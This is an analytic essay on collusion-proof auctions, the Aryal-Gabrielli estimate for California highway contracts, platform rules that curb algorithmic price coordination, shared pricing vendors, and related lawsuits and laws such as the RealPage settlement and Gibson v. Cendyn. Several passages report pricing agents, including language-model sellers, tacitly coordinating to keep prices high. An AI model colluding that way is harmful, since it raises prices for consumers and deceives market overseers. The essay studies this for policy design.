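With either pair, the seller earns 7 more from an honest report than from a hidden coalition, but 7 less than from competition. When bidders 10 and 8 collude and report it, bidder 9, an outsider, pays the extra 7. It pays 8, rather than the 1 it would pay if the coalition were hidden, because bidder 8 bids honestly instead of staying out and only the coalition gets the discount.

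Honest reports keep total value at 19 in every row, but they don't protect revenue once the coalition includes nearly everyone. The seller could set a minimum price, which would work like one more outside bid but might leave units unsold. A buyer who takes bids from suppliers is worse off because, without an outside bid, nothing limits what it must pay. It would have to announce a maximum price and risk getting no offers.

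### The California estimate

Aryal and Gabrielli estimated the rent for road contracts that California's Department of Transportation, Caltrans, awarded between January 2002 and January 2008. Caltrans takes sealed bids and normally awards each contract to the lowest bidder at the price it bid. The estimate covers 724 contracts worth $1 million to $20 million each, which Aryal and Gabrielli expected to be more vulnerable to collusion than smaller ones. The contracts were worth $2.408 billion in total, and 413 firms bid for them, averaging 4.6 bids per contract.

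To find suspects, they began with the 21 largest regular bidders and picked out every pair that had bid on the same contract at least 15 times. This gave 14 pairs, drawn from 14 firms. They then applied two tests devised by the economists Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye:

- **Independence.** Two competitors' bids should not move together once the test allows for factors that affect their costs, such as the distance to the site and how busy each firm already is.
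- **Exchangeability.** Those factors should affect both competitors' bids in the same way.

Thirteen pairs failed the first test, twelve failed the second, and every pair failed at least one. The paper's introduction mentions 15 suspects, but its tables list 14. The estimate is based on those 14 acting as a single ring, which is the worst case for Caltrans. The lower estimate is based on a ring of four firms that often bid against one another, one of which bid on 44 percent of all contracts.

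Aryal and Gabrielli inferred each firm's costs from its bids and calculated how much more Caltrans would have paid under Chen and Micali's rules. They put the increase at about $34 million with the ring of four and $107 million with the ring of 14, or 1.6 and 5 percent of spending. The state would have to raise this money through taxes, so they added 30 percent for the damage taxes do to the economy, a figure from a 1985 study. With that addition, the increase is 2.08 to 6.5 percent of spending.

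This last step combines two kinds of cost. The rent moves money from taxpayers to contractors, so only the added 30 percent is a loss to society. On these figures, that loss is between 0.48 and 1.5 percent of spending. A government that cares only about efficiency would weigh that loss against the savings from having the cheapest firm build each road, while one that cares about its budget has to count the whole rent.

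The percentages also look small partly because the suspects won a minority of the contracts. According to the paper's tables, the ring of four won 133 contracts, worth about 21 percent of spending, and the ring of 14 won 229, worth about 37 percent. If Caltrans had paid the rent only on the contracts each ring won, the prices of those contracts would have risen by roughly 7 percent for the ring of four and 12 percent for the ring of 14.

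### Two pricing rules in one paper

A more serious problem with the figures is that the paper describes two different pricing rules. In its description of the auction, the winning coalition receives the lowest bid from outside the coalition, as Chen and Micali's design requires, but in its explanation of the estimate, the price is the lowest cost among the *other members of the ring*.

Suppose a ring member can build a road for $3.0 million, its partner for $3.2 million and the cheapest outsider for $3.5 million. The correct price is $3.5 million, but the second rule gives $3.2 million. If the partner and the outsider swap costs, the second rule gives $3.5 million when the correct price is $3.2 million. If Aryal and Gabrielli used the second rule, their estimate could therefore be too low or too high.

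The mistake may be only in the paper's description. The paper says that a larger ring brings a larger mark-up, which is true of the correct rule, because a firm that joins the ring no longer limits the price the ring receives. Under the other rule, adding a firm could lower the price in a given auction but never raise it. The results don't show which rule was used. The ring of 14 won more contracts than the ring of four, so its total could be higher under either rule.

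The estimate also makes the auction look more expensive than it is. It subtracts the winner's estimated cost from the new price, but Caltrans had paid the winner's bid, which was higher than that cost. If the firm with costs of $3.0 million had bid $3.3 million and the new price were $3.5 million, Caltrans would pay an extra $0.2 million, but the formula would count $0.5 million.

The baseline matters especially when a ring member bids without any of its partners. The correct rule then pays that member what an ordinary second-price auction would, so it receives no rent for honesty. The paper's counts of wins and joint bids imply that this happened in at least 71 of the 133 contracts that the ring of four won. Using the winner's cost as the baseline would count the winner's ordinary profit on those contracts as part of the price of honesty.

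Two smaller problems add to the doubt. Aryal and Gabrielli inferred costs by assuming that every firm, including the suspects, bid competitively. Also, $34 million and $107 million are 1.4 and 4.4 percent of $2.408 billion, not 1.6 and 5 percent.

Earlier versions of the work, also based on California highway contracts, gave much higher figures. *Estimating Revenue Under Collusion-Proof Auctions* (Aryal and Gabrielli, 2012) put the extra cost at 10.8 to 48.8 percent, depending on the size of the ring. *Is Collusion Proof Auction Expensive?* (Aryal and Gabrielli, revised 2014) kept that range and suggested that the cost might explain why sellers rarely use such auctions. The later version, which puts the cost at 1.6 to 5 percent, concludes that it is too small to be the explanation. Because the estimates differ so much, the lower range is weak evidence that honest reports cost little.

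There may not have been a ring. Aryal and Gabrielli (2011), in *Testing for Collusion in Asymmetric First-Price Auctions*, studied Caltrans contracts from the same period and began with the same two tests. They then compared the costs that the suspects' bids implied under collusion with those implied under competition. The tests pointed to collusion, but the cost comparison gave no evidence of it. If the suspects were competing and continued to do so, Caltrans would owe them no rent.

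### What the rent should be compared with

Aryal and Gabrielli argue that the extra cost is not huge, because nobody knows how much the state loses by doing nothing about collusion. "In some sense, this extra cost is the price of collusion," they write. The losses can be large. Marshall and Marx, in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, point out that most choices in auction design move revenue only slightly around the second-highest value, but effective collusion can cut it to the fifth-, sixth- or tenth-highest.

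The argument works for the pairs in the two-unit sale, where revenue rises from 2 to 9 if a hidden coalition reports itself. It works less well for the highway contracts. If the suspects were a ring, the prices Caltrans paid already included the cost of undetected collusion, and any increase would add to that cost.

The defence also depends on whether the rent leads competitors to form coalitions. Suppose bidders 10 and 9 would secretly collude in a fraction q of sales and compete in the rest. In an ordinary second-price auction, the seller would earn an average of 2q + 16(1 − q). If the pair declared its coalition in the sales where it would have colluded, and still competed in the rest, the average would be 9q + 16(1 − q), which is never lower. But the pair makes a profit of 10 as a declared coalition and only 3 as competitors, so it has a reason to form a coalition for every sale. If it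 did, the seller would always earn 9, which is more than the ordinary auction's average only if q is greater than one half.

In return for the rent, the seller learns who is working with whom. This information is valuable because it is hard to get otherwise. According to *Collusion in Public Procurement*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, statistical screens for collusion often fail to provide enough proof to open an investigation. Researchers have since developed tests for bidding patterns that no model of competition is likely to explain. For example, Kei Kawai and Jun Nakabayashi studied Japanese auctions in which firms must bid again if every first bid exceeds a secret limit, and looked for signs that a cartel had chosen the winner in advance. As such tests improve, a government should be willing to pay less for coalition reports.

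Agents that coordinate tacitly have no partners to reveal, so in their case the comparison with undetected collusion does nothing to justify the auction.

Agents might instead form a real coalition to claim the rent. If bidders 10 and 9 did this rather than take turns staying out, the seller's revenue would rise from 2 to 9, while bidder 8 would lose its daily profit of 7. The seller would therefore gain by encouraging these two agents to collude openly. But it would have to offer the same terms to a pair that had been competing, and would lose 7 on every sale to that pair.

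### The promise not to prosecute

Aryal and Gabrielli consider the promise not to prosecute more important than the money. That promise would have to be almost complete, because a coalition may gain only a little by reporting honestly. Bidders 10 and 9 make 10 if they report their coalition and 9 if they hide it. If an honest report raised their expected legal penalties by more than 1, they would do better to hide. If the penalty were 100, raising their chance of having to pay it by just over one percentage point would be enough to make hiding the better choice.

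A road agency may not be able to make such a promise on its own. Caltrans does not decide whom the US Department of Justice prosecutes, and a report about one contract could help other customers show that the same firms had overcharged them. Bidders have reason to fear prosecution, since the department's website lists 399 cases involving accusations of bid rigging since 2000, according to *Assessment of Collusion Damages in First Price Auctions*.

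The department's leniency programme, which Aryal and Gabrielli suggest extending, is a precedent for such a promise, but its incentives are very different. It makes a cartel riskier to join by rewarding one member for helping to end it. Coalition reports make a coalition more profitable to keep, because they reward all the members together, who can collect the rent again at the next sale.

The two systems also treat a lone confession in opposite ways. If bidders 10 and 9 have colluded and only bidder 10 admits it, a leniency programme could let bidder 10 escape punishment and expose bidder 9 to prosecution. Chen and Micali's rules would instead fine bidder 10 and give half the fine to bidder 9. Leniency relies on the fact that real conspirators often don't count each other's losses as their own.

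A government timber sale in 1985 shows how such a partnership can break down. As Marshall and Marx recount, three companies agreed that one of them, Astoria Plywood, would win and share the logs with the other two. The logs were never shared, and the head of one of those two companies became the government's main witness.

Marshall and Marx propose making such betrayals easier instead of paying rings to report themselves. If the auctioneer conceals who has registered, a ring member can secretly bid under a second identity and avoid paying its partners. Rings that expect this may have to change their arrangements or give up. It needs no amnesty and leaves no rent, but it would do little against tacit coordination, in which the agents owe one another nothing. Marshall and Marx also expect it to be less effective against large cartels whose members deal with one another repeatedly.

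Amnesty offers little to agents that only coordinate tacitly, because American antitrust law mostly does not prohibit tacit coordination. If the agents' owners agreed to share profits and report a coalition to claim the rent, they would replace mostly lawful conduct with conduct that needs an amnesty.

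## Posted prices and shared software

Chen and Micali's auction works because one party collects the reports, allocates the units and sets every payment. Most evidence of coordination by software comes from markets where nobody has all three powers. On a shopping website, for example, each seller posts a price and each customer chooses a product.

A marketplace such as Amazon could collect coalition reports and charge fines, but its shoppers don't submit bids, which the auction relies on. In the two-unit sale, the seller sets the coalition's price using outsiders' bids, which show what the units are worth to everyone else. The marketplace would also have to pay a coalition to lower its prices. In the market that Calvano and co-authors studied, two sellers together earn 0.674 a round at the monopoly price and 0.446 at the competitive price, so a platform would have to pay them at least 0.228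 a round, about a third of their monopoly profit. Sellers who had been competing all along would have a reason to claim the same payment.

### Rewarding price cuts with attention

A platform controls which products shoppers see. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, tested two ways of using that power. Under the simpler rule, the platform displays only the cheapest few products in each round. Competing sellers then cut their prices to cost in order to win a place. Shoppers have less choice but still gain overall, provided the platform displays more than about 37 percent of the products.

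The rule works less well against sellers who collude. Suppose the platform displays one product and n sellers all charge the same high price, so each has an equal chance of being displayed. A seller that undercuts the others gets every customer for one round and then faces a price war. Collusion can last if the discount factor is above 1 − 1/n, the threshold that Ivaldi and colleagues found for sellers who share a market. A Q-learner's discount factor of 0.95 is above this threshold in any group of fewer than 20 sellers. If collusion lasts, prices fall a little, but shoppers lose more from the reduced choice than they gain from the lower prices.

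Under the second rule, the platform displays only the cheapest seller and keeps displaying it until it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. Suppose two sellers have costs of 1, neither will sell below cost, and the margin is 0.30. Under the researchers' demand formula, the most profitable price for a single displayed product is about 1.80, which earns 0.552 a round. Two colluding sellers that share this equally get 0.276 each. But a seller that wins the display and charges 1.30 earns 0.283 a round, and its rival can't displace it without selling at a loss. Each seller therefore earns more by keeping the display to itself than by sharing it, however much it values future profits, so competition for the display drives the price down to cost.

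The researchers tried both rules on Q-learners that remembered the previous round's prices. When two sellers offered fairly distinct products and neither rule applied, prices averaged 1.68, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.93. Displaying only the cheapest product cut prices by 7 percent but left shoppers about 7 percent worse off. The second rule, at its most effective, cut prices by 18 percent and left shoppers 25 percent better off.

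They also tested 10,000 combinations of learning speed and how soon the algorithms stopped experimenting for each market. The table shows how often shoppers gained when 70 percent of them saw a single product and the rest saw every product.

| Market | Cheapest product displayed | Low-priced seller keeps its place |
|---|---|---|
| Two sellers, distinct products | 13% | 68% |
| Two sellers, similar products | 83% | 80% |
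| Three sellers, distinct products | 0% | 98% |

The second rule is clearly better for distinct products. For similar products, it helps shoppers about as often as the first rule, but the gains are larger. It can be harder for algorithms to learn, though, because if the margin is too wide, a seller can change its price substantially without winning or losing the place. The seller then gets little evidence that a lower price would be more profitable. Algorithms that could also track which seller held the place responded better, and the largest gain for shoppers rose from 25 to 50 percent. A platform should therefore explain the rule to sellers so that they can program their software to take it into account.

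Johnson and colleagues (2023) conclude that such rules work by stopping algorithms from rotating customers among themselves. Bidders 10 and 9 can take turns in the two-unit sale because each gets its turn back, but a seller that can keep its place on the page has no reason to give it up. The platform doesn't need to know whether the sellers have an agreement, so the rule can work against tacit coordination that coalition reports would miss.

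But the platform may not want lower prices. The seller in the two-unit sale loses money when bidders hold back, whereas a marketplace that takes a share of sellers' revenue may profit from high prices. In a supplement, Johnson and colleagues show that both rules reduce such a platform's income if sellers' costs are close to zero. Lower prices might attract enough new shoppers to make up for the loss. In the experiments with two sellers of distinct products, the second rule would do this only if each 1 percent gain to shoppers brought in about 2 percent more of them. With similar products, 0.3 percent would be enough.

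Sellers can also buy visibility. *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* (2026) points out that a change in how a platform ranks products also changes what advertising is worth to sellers. Sellers on Amazon bid for sponsored places, and Alibaba's paid-search ranking combines sellers' bids with measures of quality and popularity. A seller that loses its place by charging too much may be able to buy a sponsored one. Platforms sell these places by auction, so there is again an auctioneer that could ask bidders about their coalitions.

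Platforms can harm consumers further by recommending prices to sellers. Hickok (2024) studied platforms that base these recommendations on their private information about demand. In simulations with pricing algorithms, adding the recommendations reduced consumers' gains from trade by 31 percent on average.

### When a shared supplier makes a coalition

Rivals can also get advice from a common supplier. Competing landlords license the same rent software, advertisers hire the same agency, and many firms run agents on the same few language models. Coalition reports could help most here, because the supplier knows which rivals it serves.

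Firms that share a supplier are a coalition in Chen and Micali's sense only if the supplier makes decisions for their joint profit, so that it would let one client lose if another could gain more. Suppose an agency bids for both bidder 9 and bidder 10. Keeping bidder 9 out of the two-unit sale would cost bidder 9 a profit of 1 and save bidder 10 a payment of 7. If the agency would do this, and could compensate bidder 9 through a lower fee, the two bidders are a coalition. If it instead runs a separate program to maximize each client's own profit, each client can truthfully report that it is independent.

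An agency avoids several problems that separate agents have with coalition reports. It fills in both clients' reports, so neither has to guess whom to name, and neither can collect compensation by denying that the other is its partner. It also receives a single bill of 9 for the two units. If it charges 5 to bidder 10 and 4 to bidder 9, each makes a profit of 5, more than either would make alone.

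The same discount would reward the agency for signing up more competitors. If bidder 8 also became a client, the coalition's profit would rise from 10 to 18, and the seller's revenue would fall from 9 to 1.

In *From Mad Men to Maths Men* (2021), Francesco Decarolis and Gabriele Rovigatti studied nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions, using mergers between advertising agencies to measure the effect of having fewer agencies bid for more of the advertisers. They estimated that the average rise in concentration reduced Google's revenue by about 11 percent. Coordinated bidding may not explain the whole drop, since a larger agency can also have more data and better software. In a theoretical study, Decarolis, Maris Goldmanis and Antonio Penta found that agencies bidding for several advertisers did less harm to revenue and efficiency under VCG rules than under the generalised second-price auctions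 that search engines have used. Chen and Micali's theorem applies to an auction of identical units, so it doesn't automatically extend to advertising auctions, where places on a page differ in value.

Other shared suppliers only make their clients behave alike. The two sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiments used the same language model, but each copy had instructions to maximise its own seller's profit. Ordinary repricing software can have a similar effect. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), an experimental study of such tools, notes that they give users information about "price wars" and advice on avoiding them. If rival sellers all follow that advice, prices could stay high even though the software never sacrifices one customer's profit for another's.

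A vendor might design its recommendations to raise its clients' total profit while leaving each client free to reject them. The clients would then act as a coalition only while they all followed the advice. If two hotels each independently accepted 90 percent of recommendations, both would follow the software 81 percent of the time. Reporting a coalition would be risky for such clients, because one could overrule the software's report and collect compensation at the other's expense.

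### RealPage and the Las Vegas hotels

Courts, by contrast, consider whether the firms agreed to restrain competition. The best-known case is the US Department of Justice's August 2024 suit against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, alleges that landlords made two kinds of agreement: to share private information, such as lease terms and occupancy, through the software, and to use a product designed to align their prices. For example, the software allegedly never recommended a rent below a floor based on competitors' data, but would recommend one above the corresponding ceiling.

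Under the settlement, with narrow exceptions, RealPage can't use competing landlords' private data to recommend a rent. It can train its models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Its software must let recommendations fall below the floor by the same percentage as they can rise above the ceiling, and each landlord must choose that percentage. RealPage also can't require or pay landlords to accept its recommendations.

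The government can verify much of this. It appoints a monitor for three years, at RealPage's expense, and can inspect the software's code. RealPage's general counsel must certify compliance every year, and its pricing advisers must attest under penalty of perjury that they haven't passed on competitors' private data. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) contains no admission of wrongdoing. Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* that a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026.

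Renters also brought class actions against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators, and a federal court has approved settlements of those suits, according to Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states has told the court in the government's case that the federal deal doesn't end their own claims.

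The federal settlement lets landlords use the same software with public data. A critic quoted by the news site Common Dreams objected that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". That is true if the landlords have agreed to fix prices. But the settlement offers little protection if each landlord's software has learned from public rents that undercutting is unprofitable.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the first ruling by an American appeals court on pricing software, the Ninth Circuit held that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip didn't restrain competition by independently licensing the same program, even if prices then rose. Guests had sued the hotels over the program, which recommended room prices at least once a day. The court said the hotels would "undoubtedly" have broken the law if they had agreed among themselves to follow the software's recommendations.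 But the guests hadn't alleged that the vendor shared one hotel's confidential data with another, the hotels could reject the recommendations, and they had adopted the software over about a decade. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* reports.

Three months later, another appeals court revived a similar case about casino hotels in Atlantic City that used software from the same vendor. The law firm Paul Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* explains that the court found it plausible that the hotels had agreed to fix prices through the software, though the plaintiffs still have to prove it. The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the Las Vegas guests had dropped their claim of an agreement among the hotels before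 the court in their case ruled. Neither decision makes it unlawful for separate programs to learn to keep prices high.

### New rules in California, New York and Europe

California's antitrust law AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, covers pricing methods that two or more people use and that rely on competitors' data, public or private. Firms may not use or distribute such a method as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coerce anyone into adopting the prices it recommends. The law also makes it easier to bring a case, because plaintiffs' complaints no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

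New York's rule for rented homes, in force since December 2025, goes further. It covers software that collects information from several landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other lease terms. A landlord may not knowingly or recklessly set rents based on these recommendations, even if it has never made a deal with another landlord. A separate New York law requires firms to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, but firms don't have to name the vendor or the rivals it serves.

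European Union competition law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" in which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation. It still lets each firm adapt independently to what its rivals do. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission warns that firms can't escape liability by blaming an algorithm. The leading case on shared software is *Eturas*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2016. The operator of a booking system had told Lithuanian travel agencies that it was capping online discounts at 3 percent. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice, unless they publicly distanced themselves from it, reported it or offered other evidence that they hadn't taken part.

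| Rule | What firms must avoid | What they must disclose | Coordination without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealPage settlement | Competitors' private data, one-sided price limits | Records, code and yearly certificates, to the government | Reached only by limiting RealPage's data and design |
| US antitrust law after *Gibson* | Agreeing with rivals to follow shared recommendations | Nothing routine | Not reached |
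| California | Shared pricing methods used in a conspiracy or imposed by coercion | No list of vendors | Reached only if there is coercion |
| New York, rented homes | Rents based on software that combines landlords' data | No list of vendors | Reached if landlords share such software |
| EU competition law | Agreements and concerted practices | Nothing routine | Not reached if firms adapt independently |

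The EU's Digital Services Act also requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations, as *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* notes. These explanations would help sellers program their software to respond to a rule that rewards price cuts, but regulators wouldn't learn from them which sellers share a vendor.

Some proposals would also restrict what algorithms can learn from one another. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that a complete ban on implicit information exchange would rule out good learning algorithms too. In their example, a learner has three possible actions, with payoffs of 0.5, −1 and 0 in the first half of the rounds and −1, 1 and 0 in the second half. No single action would average more than 0 across all rounds.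 But a learner that passes the calibrated-regret test must average at least 0.25, because it has to use the first action while its payoff is positive and later switch to the second often enough. The learner benefits from information in its own record, without receiving any message from a rival.

The researchers proved that this can also happen when the changing payoffs come from another learner of a common type. They consider the California and New York laws misguided attempts to suppress such information. Their criticism is weaker against those laws, which mainly concern software shared by several firms, than it would be against a rule requiring every algorithm to be independent. Hartline and colleagues themselves recommend closer scrutiny of shared vendors.

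### Disclosing the vendor

A law could require every firm to tell a regulator which company supplies its pricing software. The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in January 2025, comes close to this by letting antitrust authorities demand information about a firm's pricing algorithm. The table compares a general duty to name the vendor with a coalition report.

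| | Coalition report | Vendor disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the answer | The members of the coalition | The firm, and the vendor for all its clients |
| Who can check it | The seller, but only against the partners' reports | A regulator with access to contracts, payments and the vendor's client list |
| Cost of naming someone falsely | A fine of 2t if the other bidder denies it | A legal penalty, if the regulator finds out |
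| Cost of hiding a connection | The lost discount, if all the partners hide it | A legal penalty, if the regulator finds out |

The vendor question is easier to answer truthfully. A firm knows whom it pays for software, even if its agent has no information about which rivals use the same product. Two firms can't easily hide a shared vendor by coordinating their answers, because the vendor has its own records. The regulator also doesn't have to offer a discount or a promise not to prosecute to get an answer.

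But the regulator learns much less from the answer. If four bidders independently choose among four equally popular vendors, there is about a 91 percent chance that at least two will pick the same one. The regulator would then have to find out whether the vendor pools its clients' data and whose profit its software maximises. The RealPage settlement gives the government access to code and records it could use to answer such questions, but few regulators could examine every vendor so closely.

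Vendor disclosure would also miss coordination between different vendors' products. In Lee's markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers, a disclosure form would have shown that each pair shared a supplier, but not that all four sellers were keeping prices high together.

An auctioneer could use the information better than a regulator of posted prices could, because the auctioneer can change how it treats the bidders. If the seller in the two-unit sale learned that one agency controlled bidders 10 and 9, it could switch from Chen and Micali's rules to Kudva and colleagues' design and collect 16 instead of 9.

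Whether the agency gains from being honest depends on which rules the seller chooses. Chen and Micali's rules reward the pair for reporting its connection. Under Kudva and colleagues' rules, the pair makes 3 if the seller knows about the connection and 9 if the seller doesn't. A seller that wants the higher revenue therefore can't rely on the agency to volunteer its client list, and would need to check contracts, payment accounts or the logins that control the bids.
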